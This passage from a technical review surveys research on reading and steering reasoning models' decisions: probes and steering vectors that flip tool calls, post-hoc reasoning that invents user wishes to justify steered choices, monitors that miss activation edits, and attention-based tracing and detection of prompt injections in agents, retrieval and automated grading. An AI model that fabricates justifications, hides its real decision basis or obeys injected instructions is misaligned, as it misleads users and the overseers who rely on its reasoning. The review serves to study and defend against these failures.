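which leaves everything in the activation except its component along $v$. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, and in up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a logic benchmark. Removal doesn't push the model toward any particular answer, which makes it a useful complement to steering.

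### Deciding whether to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied one of the most common decisions an agent makes, whether to call a tool or reply without one. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on When2Call and BFCL, benchmarks that mix requests the available tools can handle with requests they can't.

A logistic probe at the last prompt token predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above .90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above .95 in three. The signal weakened 5% to 10% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the remaining cases.

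Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from the same position, again as a difference between two averages, and tested it on 100 new examples in each direction. At the highest strength they tried, the choice flipped this often:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
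| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. The direction therefore has a specific effect on tool use, though the strength of that effect varies widely.

When steering flipped a model's decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new one. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning noted the same problem but concluded that the user might want the volume tool, and the model set the volume to 100. Two judge models classified the steered responses by how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning included invented facts, default settings or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged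 an obstacle and dismissed it.

When steering suppressed a call, the main change in 18 of the 27 flips on which the judges agreed for the same model and benchmark was much more hedging and re-evaluation. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether it also needed the state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and ended by asking for more information. A careful monitor might notice something wrong in either kind of case, for example that nobody had asked for full volume, but it couldn't tell from the text that someone had edited the activations.

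These flips look like reasoning written to defend a settled decision, which Cox and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning. But there is another explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their vector from the last prompt token but added it throughout prefill and generation. The steering could therefore have tilted each sentence of the reasoning a little, and the tilted reasoning could then have produced the decision. One result points that way. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the same steering induced calls in 29% of When2Call examples, compared with 62% when it reasoned. If the reasoning were mere decoration, leaving it out shouldn't cut the effect by half. (Longer outputs also get more steering in total, which may account for part of the difference.)

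The limes example supports the opposite view, because the answer changed while the stated premises stayed the same. It isn't decisive either, because Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from there. A cleaner experiment would steer only the activation at the last prompt token.

Activations can also predict a decision without having much influence on it. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had almost no effect on any task, including anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write. Tool use in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B shows that this isn't true of every reasoning model and every decision, but the gpt-oss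 result is a good reason not to treat a high AUROC as proof of causation.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to follow the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, throughout their reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text so far. The monitor could also report that the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

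A probe on a single token did little better than chance here. The version that worked learns which of the tokens so far to weight and combines their activations. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, this probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% directly after the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

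On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope is 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. If a probe's accuracy rose from .85 to .95 during the reasoning and a monitor's from .35 to .95, the slopes would differ by about 0.5. A value near zero means that the two improve at the same pace, which could also happen if the probe kept a constant lead. On the hard questions, the probe started too low to have much of a lead. For gpt-oss-120b, the slope differences are 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap between easy and hard questions is much smaller.

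The monitor's late start shows only that the text hadn't disclosed the answer yet. A capable model could guess DeepSeek's answer to many recall questions without reading any reasoning, but the option to report no answer made the monitor less likely to solve the question itself. Much of the remaining text also contributed little. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the easy questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

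Even on easy questions, some of the deliberation was real. In 215 of 522 runs, the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it. In the other runs, each reasoning step was more than twice as likely to include backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realization. One question was about the output of a line of Python code. The probe favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as the model reasoned. Once the reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, both the text and the probe switched to a different option.

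The probe decoded more of the easy answers early in larger models. Its accuracy started near chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter member of the DeepSeek-R1 family but was high almost immediately in the full 671-billion-parameter model.

### The word about to be written

A probe can seem to detect a decision when it has only detected the next word. A model that compares several candidate answers in its reasoning has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activation must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name happens to be the final answer, a probe trained to predict final answers will score well.

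Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, compared how well activations predict the next candidate a model names and its final answer, in cases where the two differ. They had models solve synthetic puzzles with several candidates. At the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, close to its baseline of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, 86.7% and 24.0%.

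The final answer became readable just before it appeared. Accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, .393 four tokens before, and .857 one token before. Someone who tested only the last position might have concluded that the model had already decided.

Han and colleagues tested whether the second probe was too weak to detect an answer present in the activations. They added a known answer signal and retrained the probe. Even with the signal at a tenth of full strength, accuracy reached .317. Any natural signal of the same form must be weaker than that, although the model could represent its answer in a form this probe can't detect.

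They also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This shows that the name the model writes next may have little to do with its final answer. But they call the experiment exploratory, and it can't show that the final answer is insensitive to such changes in general.

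The pattern reversed in a second setting, which used Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions and a probe that combined tokens as Boppana's did. Both targets were readable, but the final answer was easier to read. Probe accuracy exceeded the baseline by .628 for the final answer and by .230 for the next option named. The final answer was also readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option, so the probe can't have been reading a copy of recent text. The two settings differed in model, task, probe type and positions. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference caused the reversal, but some of the probes they needed failed to train.

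The objection applies mainly to probes placed inside the reasoning. At the last prompt token, the next word is normally the start of the reasoning, not the name of an answer, so the objection doesn't explain away the results on anachronisms or tool calls. A broader version might, because the activation must contain what the model needs for its opening sentence, and a model that is going to call a tool may well open differently from one that isn't. A careful test would try to predict the opening words as well as the decision.

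### Decisions that form late

In the synthetic puzzles, the probe could not detect the final answer at the end of the prompt. It was right 17.8% of the time, with chance at 18.0%, although Qwen3.5-4B went on to solve nearly all of the puzzles. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a similar pattern on tasks that require a procedure, such as determining whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. On that task, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted and exceeded 90% only after the final count. Simpler tasks gave a rough early signal, which they attribute to pattern matching. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, reports early commitment in under 5% of cases when models generate their own reasoning.

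Judgments, like the results of calculations, can form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak up or stay silent. A probe before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of .664, only slightly better than the .631 reached by a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. The probe stayed between .64 and .68 through three quarters of the reasoning and reached .976 at the end, though the last figure may partly reflect a conclusion already written in the text. With complete conversations instead of short excerpts, there was a modest early signal beyond what the text could explain.

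Mendi and Bent also trained the same model to decide without reasoning. The decision was then readable at the last prompt token with an AUROC of .997. The same network can therefore have a decision ready by the end of the prompt or work it out during reasoning, depending on how it is trained and run.

Their text-only classifier is a control that other results also need. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so anyone reading them can predict that the model won't call one. A probe would classify those prompts correctly even if the activations contained nothing resembling a decision. Steering partly addresses this concern for tool calls, since steering couldn't act on an empty list, but the size of the AUROC is hard to interpret without the text-only comparison.

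### From a readable answer to a commitment

Researchers use "commitment" for quite different things. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses it for the point at which the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers stabilize, before any answer appears in the text. It adds that this doesn't prove the written reasoning unfaithful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sets a strict test for step-by-step calculations. It asks for a direct answer at successive points in the reasoning and records $A_k=1$ if the answer at point $k$ is correct. Commitment is then

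$$k^{*}=\min\{k: A_j=1\ \text{for every}\ j\ge k\}$$

If a model's answers at six points are right, wrong, wrong, right, right and right, the correct answer is available at the first point, but the model commits to it only at the fourth. In that experiment, the models could often give the correct answer straight from the prompt, but then stopped giving it during the reasoning and reached a stable answer only near the end.

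In other work, decisions settle closer to the middle of the reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a locked door, and repeatedly interrupted its reasoning to force a choice among four moves. Early in the reasoning, the move it eventually made had a probability of .35, compared with .25 for guessing. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through. The decision almost always settled before the text announced a choice, typically by about 500 tokens, so a monitor reading the reasoning would usually detect it late.

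Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often settles in a single sentence, 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They excluded every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their figures don't measure how often an answer is settled by the end of the prompt. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning before that sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case the model could still rely on the intact earlier text, but it suggests that the later text mattered much less.

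An answer can also be almost perfectly readable from activations and still be easy to change by editing the reasoning. For anachronisms, the AUROC was .988 or higher in all five models. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, 2% to 14% of the answers changed, so the text was mostly unnecessary. But a version edited to imply the opposite conclusion changed 52% to 78% of them. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the forced move also followed reasoning copied from a different decision, while changing the activations gave only limited control.

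A small experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) shows how uncertain these readings can be. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which answer Qwen was leaning toward shortly before it gave its recommendation. In five of six runs that correctly ended in "drive", the reading was still "walk". Jo considers this consistent with a default that longer reasoning sometimes overrides at the last moment. But because the reading came immediately before the model recommended driving, the method could equally be detecting how strongly the question suggests walking, not what the model has decided, and six runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

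If an answer can be read from the activations before the first reasoning token, that is good evidence that the model starts with a lean toward it, and that the answer may not have come from the reasoning. To call this lean a commitment, we would also want to know that the answer stays the same through the reasoning, and that changing the early activation alone changes the outcome.

### Why the reading doesn't identify the cause

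Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt shows that the purchasing agent is already leaning toward approving the supplier. The cause might be the supplier's boast, delivery terms that are in fact good, or the way the employee phrased the request. By the last token, dozens of layers have mixed all of these into one vector, and the probe reduces that vector to a single number, which very different prompts can also produce.

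Steering shows that moving an activation along the tool-call direction affects tool calls, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt had moved it there. The experiments on anachronisms and tool calls didn't vary any cues, so they can't show that a cue caused the early decision.

To find the cause, we can compare the probe's readings, as well as the verdicts, with and without the boast, as in the cue experiments. If the estimated chance of approval is .85 with the boast and .84 without it, the decision was readable early and the boast had almost no effect on it. If the estimate drops to .40 without the boast, the boast contributed to the early lean toward approval, and patching could help show where.

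A probe can also predict whether a model will answer correctly without predicting the answer itself. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) predicted from the first four reasoning tokens whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of .84. The AUROC was lower among easy problems alone (.77) and hard problems alone (.72), so part of the signal was the difficulty of the problem. Predicting that a model will probably fail also doesn't identify what in the prompt misled it.

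Researchers can also train a probe to detect the influence itself. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used questions with hints and trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning to predict whether the model would go on to rationalize the hinted option. According to Jo, who reviews this literature, these probes matched or outperformed monitors that read the entire chain of thought. Predicting rationalization is much closer to what monitoring requires. But the training requires many runs in which researchers already know what the hint was and whether it influenced the model, and a probe trained on hints may not detect the influence of a boast on a supplier's web page.

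## Measuring influence by attention weights

A probe can't show which words in the prompt changed its reading. A researcher can look for them using attention weights, for example by adding up the weight on the supplier's boast while the agent writes its verdict and comparing it with the weight on the company's policy. The weights are fairly easy to collect from any model whose internals are open, because the model has to compute them anyway. But they are an unreliable measure of influence, because a passage can receive a large share of the weight and have little influence on the answer, or receive a small share and have a large influence.

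### From weights to a suspect

Suppose the agent has approved the supplier, and an investigator wants to know which passage in its input was responsible. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, begin with the simplest way to find out. They feed the prompt and the finished response into a model together and record how much weight each response token gives to each prompt token. The score of prompt token $i$ is the average over all $L$ layers, all $H$ heads in each layer and all $|Y|$ tokens of the response:

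$$a_i=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}w^{l,h}_{j\to i}$$

A passage's score is the average of $a_i$ over its tokens, and the passages with the highest scores are the suspects.

This measure counts only direct attention from the response to the prompt. In the middle layers, the vector for the last word on the supplier's page may already contain information from the boast. Attention to that word then passes the boast's content along, but the measure doesn't count it toward the boast. The final verdict's tokens may also attend mostly to the chain of thought, which in turn attended to the boast, so scoring only the verdict can understate the boast's influence.

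### Opening tokens and punctuation

The first token of the sequence gets more attention weight than any other in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). This token is often only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that gets a lot of weight but carries little information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token gets 20% to 50% of the total weight in some cases.

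Sinks exist because the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In training, the head learns to put the surplus weight on a token that is always available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the mask lets every later token attend to the first one, whose vector never takes in anything from the rest of the prompt.

A token's meaning seems to play no part in whether it becomes an attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained on text with one fixed token inserted at a chosen position. The inserted token became the sink when it was near the beginning, but when it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token remained the sink. The numbers in a sink's value vector also vary much less than those in other tokens' value vectors, which suggests that the sink's large attention weight multiplies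 a vector with little content.

An investigator can ignore the first token. Punctuation is harder because it occurs inside the passages under suspicion. Wang and colleagues found that the weight within a passage tends to collect on a few tokens such as periods, while the weights on the other tokens are noisy. They suspect that the model uses the period to gather information about the sentence before it. If so, weight on a period is useful evidence about the sentence's influence, but the weights won't show which words in the sentence mattered.

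Wang and colleagues therefore average only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. In one 100-token passage, for example, five tokens might score .02 and the rest .0002, for an average of .00119. In another of the same length, every token might score .0012. The plain average ranks the second passage slightly higher, although no token in it stands out. The top-five average is .02 for the first passage and .0012 for the second.

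### Passages that repeat each other

Weights also mislead when several passages push toward the same answer. In the softmax example from the beginning, token D had a score of 3 and took .644 of the weight from A, B and C. If the supplier repeats its boast on a second page and the new token also scores 3, each copy gets .392. With a third copy, each gets .281. The three copies together hold .844 of the weight, so the boast gets more weight overall even though each copy looks less important.

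Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest weight, $\alpha_{\max}$, that any of $m$ such tokens can get:

$$\alpha_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m}\sqrt{\lambda/d}\right]}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $\lambda$ measures how much the keys of the $m$ tokens differ from one another. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$. The formula is less helpful when they differ, because for any fixed $\lambda$ above zero the limit eventually rises back toward 1 as $m$ grows. The accompanying experiment is more convincing. Wang and colleagues replaced more and more clean documents with planted ones that supported the same false answer, keeping the length constant, and the largest weight on a planted token fell steadily.

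To address this, AttnTrace scores 30 random selections of the passages, each containing 40% of them. When one copy of the boast is in a selection, each of the other copies is there only about 40% of the time, so the attention weight is usually split among fewer copies. AttnTrace combines this sampling with the top-five average.

They compared it with other methods in two settings. In the first, they planted the same instruction five times in documents that averaged about 11,000 words. In the second, they planted five false passages in a collection from which a search system retrieved 50 passages. Each method had to flag five pieces of text as planted, and precision is the share of those that really were.

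| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | Planted falsehoods: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention average | .77 | 2.1 | .75 | 0.8 |
| AttnTrace | .99 | 21.7 | .95 | 8.1 |
| Show the model one passage at a time | .94 | 4.2 | .77 | 2.1 |
| Remove one passage at a time | .17 | 192.1 | .27 | 27.1 |
| TracLLM, which tests combinations | .94 | 403.7 | .80 | 135.3 |

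Removing one passage at a time does so badly because, when a passage is repeated, the remaining copies still lead the model to the same answer, and no single copy appears to matter. An experimenter who deletes the supplier's boast to test its influence should check that the page doesn't make the same claim elsewhere.

AttnTrace is much faster than TracLLM. For planted instructions, though, showing the model each passage alone was almost as accurate as AttnTrace and five times as fast. AttnTrace's extra running time was worthwhile mainly for planted falsehoods.

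Wang and colleagues also checked whether the passages AttnTrace named had caused the result. With three copies of an instruction planted in each document, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, but only 1% of the time after they deleted the five named passages. This is good evidence that attention can locate a blatant manipulation. That is much easier than tracing a boast that tips a close decision, because the planted instruction stated the answer the model gave. AttnTrace also names five passages even when nothing has been planted, so an investigator needs another reason to suspect manipulation.

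Outsiders can't read the weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues gave the prompt and GPT-5's response to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention instead. This worked about as well as tracing Llama's own responses, with recall of .92 and .93 respectively, perhaps because any model would react to such a direct instruction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed parts of prompts that asked ordinary yes-or-no questions and compared which parts mattered to different models. Median agreement was only .451 for sentences, and agreement fell to .168 for single words. A small open model may therefore be a poor guide to which remark influenced a large closed one.

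### Position in the prompt

A passage's position in the prompt can affect how a model uses it, even though position is not a good reason for a verdict. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models used relevant information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes a common explanation, which is that tokens near both ends get high attention weights regardless of their relevance.

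To measure a position effect, experimenters have to move a passage and change nothing else. *Mixing Matters* (2026) uses questions that come with ten documents, one of which contains the answer. Each question appears in ten prompts that differ only in where that document sits. Primacy is accuracy with the answer document at the start minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency is accuracy with it at the end minus accuracy with it in the middle. As a check, the experimenters also moved a stand-in for the answer document, and primacy was close to zero.

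*Lost at the End* (2026) reports a different pattern from the one Liu and colleagues found. A model that used retrieved text to answer questions about images was right 45.2% of the time when the evidence came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. By the definitions above, primacy is 12.9 percentage points and recency is −3.7. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 2.6 points higher when the evidence came first and more than 8 points higher in each of the other two positions, so the gap narrowed but didn't close.

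*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews other results and concludes that positional bias depends on the model, the length of the input and the task. Some models favor the beginning of the input and others the end. In realistic retrieval the bias can nearly disappear, because the irrelevant passages also vary in position and gain or lose from it.

Position bias seems to have largely disappeared in the strongest models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in five languages and found a pronounced bias below 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English, but much less in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason before answering showed almost no bias.

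That is encouraging, though most of these tests measure whether a model finds a correct answer. Reasoning can help with that because the model can return to a document it neglected at first. It may not help in the same way if the supplier's boast has more effect at the top of a page than at the bottom, because no fact in the prompt determines how much a boast should count.

Position also complicates attribution. If the last passage in the prompt gets a high attention weight regardless of its source, its rank among the possible influences partly reflects its position. A fair comparison would measure the same passage's weight in several positions.

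### A detector based on distraction

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) use attention at the end of prefill to detect a prompt injection before the model writes anything, whereas attribution starts from a finished response. They measure how much of the last prompt token's attention goes to the user's instruction. In some heads, this amount drops sharply when the data contains an injected instruction, and the attention moves to the injected text. They call this the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also left less total attention on the original instruction.

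Most heads don't show the effect clearly, so the method first selects those that do. Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences, made a second version of each with a crude injected command, and kept the heads that satisfy

$$\mu_{\text{clean}}-4\sigma_{\text{clean}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a head's attention to the instruction. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, only 0.3% of heads pass, which is about three of 1,024. On a public set of short prompts called deepset, these few heads gave an AUROC of .986, while averaging over all heads gave .821.

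The detector's output is the focus score. The paper defines it as the average attention to the instruction in the selected heads. The published code computes a ratio instead, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out. If $A(I)$ is a head's total attention to the instruction and $A(D)$ its total attention to the data, then

$$FS=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

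and the detector averages this over the selected heads. A low score counts as a sign of injection.

Suppose the employee's request gets .30 of the last token's attention and the supplier's page gets .10. The focus score is .30/.40, or .75. The score excludes the remaining .60, which goes to the first token, the role tags and so on. Then someone adds an instruction to the page, and the request's share falls to .12 while the page's rises to .28. The score drops to .30, and the detector raises an alarm.

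A long page can produce the same score without any attack. Suppose a harmless page is seven times as long, but each token attracts no more attention than before. The page's share before normalization grows from .10 to .70, while everything else stays the same. The total is then 1.60, and dividing by it gives .19 for the request and .44 for the page. The focus score is again .30.

Hung and colleagues reported that longer data lowered the score only slightly. But they tested on short, flat texts, while agents often read long tool outputs full of records and field names.

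### The test on agents

Kawasaki and Lee ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, with the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. They used the same five open models as Hung and colleagues, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and corrected an error in the original code that had shifted the boundaries between instruction and data. When they selected attention heads using synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was .97 on deepset and .57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. The focus scores of clean and attacked runs largely overlapped.

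They then tried a different way of using the same measurements. Their classifier takes the focus scores of all heads and gives each head a weight of roughly

$$w=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}+\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

so that a head counts for more if its score changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. The weight can be negative or positive, which means the classifier can also use heads whose attention to the instruction rises. The table gives average AUROCs across the five models.

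| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, trained on similar data | All-head classifier, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | .97 | .98 | .92 |
| AgentDojo (banking and workplace chat) | .57 | .62 | .94 |
| InjecAgent (single tool calls) | .72 | .95 | .94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | .89 | .93 | .89 |

The new classifier is much better on AgentDojo and no better anywhere else in this comparison. Its .94 comes from only 51 samples, split between training and testing. Kawasaki and Lee resampled the test data and put the plausible range at about .84 to 1.00, which doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. The set was small because storing every head's full attention map raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

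The classifier also must be trained on agent data. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other sets, it reached only .62 to .65 on AgentDojo. A company that wanted to protect its purchasing agent this way would need examples of attacks on a similar agent.

The signs of the weights help explain the failure. In Qwen2-1.5B, the one model they examined this closely, nearly all of the classifier's weight on deepset and the emails fell on heads that attended less to the instruction during an attack, as Hung and colleagues would expect. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads attended to it more, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads. The exact percentage is unreliable because the signs for a quarter of the heads were too sensitive to small changes in the training data, but distraction is clearly not the only effect in that setting.

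Kawasaki and Lee blame the length and structure of tool outputs, but length alone probably doesn't explain it. When Wang and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on documents of about 11,000 words, its AUROC ranged from .70 to 1.00 depending on the type of attack. When they used AttnTrace to pick out the three most influential passages and ran Attention Tracker on only those, its AUROC was at least .95 for every type. This supports the idea that surrounding text can obscure the signal, but some attacks were easy to detect even in very long documents.

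None of these tests included a cue like the supplier's boast, which contains no instruction. There is no particular reason to expect the boast to pull attention away from the employee's request.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's output before chat models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers that read a text with a bidirectional recurrent network and then combined the words' vectors using a single set of attention weights. They argued that if the weights explain the output, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

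Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match each word's effect on the prediction, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. They removed words one at a time, ranked them by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The average rank correlation was between .05 and .44, depending on the task. In one negative movie review, attention fell mostly on the word "waste", which seems to explain the prediction, but they found another set of weights that favored "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

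The recurrent network is probably part of the reason, because it mixes information between neighboring words before the attention step, so much of what "waste" contributes is also available elsewhere. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlations between attention and a gradient-based measure were .48 to .84, compared with .08 to .47 for the recurrent network. Transformers mix context between tokens in every layer, so the worry applies to them too.

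Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, bypassing the parts of the model that normally compute them. Finding other weights that give the same answer doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. It also doesn't show that the original weights explain nothing, since an output can have more than one valid explanation.

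Wiegreffe and Pinter also noticed that some of the tasks didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored .960, compared with .964 for the normal model, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights has little effect there. For the remaining tasks, they trained full models to make the same predictions as the normal models but with attention weights as different as possible. The resulting weights differed less from the normal ones than those Jain and Wallace had found.

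They then tested different sets of attention weights in a very simple network that sees each word without its context. On movie reviews, it scored .905 with the original model's weights, .863 with equal weights and .700 with the adversarial model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words are useful. In one of the four tasks, predicting a type of anemia from hospital records, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones.

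Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that trained weights can pick out words that are informative for a task. But to explain why the agent approved this supplier, an investigator has to show that the verdict would have been different without the boast. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments don't establish that attention weights can reveal this, and Jain and Wallace's correlations are a reason to doubt it.

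*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A modern language model has hundreds of attention heads or more, so the old results don't carry over directly. Newer evidence also gives little support for measuring influence by attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Where a model had a strong tendency to use the word, the weights were almost the same whether or not the instruction worked. The forbidden word got .011 of the attention when the model failed and .012 when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" got .006 either way.

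### What ablation adds

Ablation means removing something and running the model again. Researchers can delete a passage from the prompt, block the attention from one group of tokens to another, or switch off an attention head. Deleting the boast measures its total effect, while blocking attention to it tests whether the effect depends on that attention.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head ablation the strongest available method for establishing what causes a network's behavior, but with two reservations. Removing a head can put the model in a state it never encountered in training, so a drop in performance may partly reflect general damage. A head may also do several jobs, so removing it would disrupt more than the job being studied. A good experiment therefore also removes something of similar size that shouldn't affect the behavior, for comparison.

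Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, includes such a control and gives the clearest recent case of attention without influence. Ou asked reasoning models for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone, and made them treat another topic, such as a quark, as the one requested. To do this, Ou recorded a model's activations as it prepared to write about quarks, extracted the part specific to that topic, and added it to the activations at the end of the cellphone prompt during prefill. Four models then wrote about the planted topic in 95 of 96 runs.

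The attention weights alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was still using the true topic. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the edit raised attention to the true topic to between 2 and 3.4 times its normal level. Ou then blocked attention to the true topic. In an unedited run, this made the model lose the topic every time, while blocking an equal amount of attention to random tokens did no harm. In an edited run, the block changed nothing, and the model still wrote about the planted topic every time. The 14-billion-parameter version gave the same result.

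So the same attention was essential in one condition but irrelevant in the other. The amount of attention also poorly predicted its effect in the unedited runs. The last few positions of the prompt supplied only 6% to 8% of all attention to the true topic, but blocking that part alone eliminated the topic in 92% of the 7-billion-parameter model's runs and only 25% of the larger model's.

A further experiment shows that a head can attend to one name and transmit another. Ou used sentences that a model normally completes with a name from earlier in the text, and edited the activations to favor a different name. The heads that copy the name still attended to the original name, at 100% to 120% of the usual strength, but they passed on the planted name through the value vectors.

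Because Ou edited activations directly, the result doesn't show that words on a web page could produce the same mismatch between attention and behavior. One comparison suggests that text has a weaker effect than activation edits. When Ou asked for the wrong topic in plain words and then added a sentence naming the right one, the model followed the correction in six of eight cases. After an activation edit, the same kind of correction brought back the true topic alone in only 3% of runs.

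An example with ordinary text comes from automatic grading. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, injected instructions into students' answers and tested three defensive instructions on Qwen3-4B. The defense that got the most attention, about .090, reduced attention to the injected text by 32%. Another got only .073 but reduced that attention by 54.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that competition for attention can't fully explain how well a defense works.

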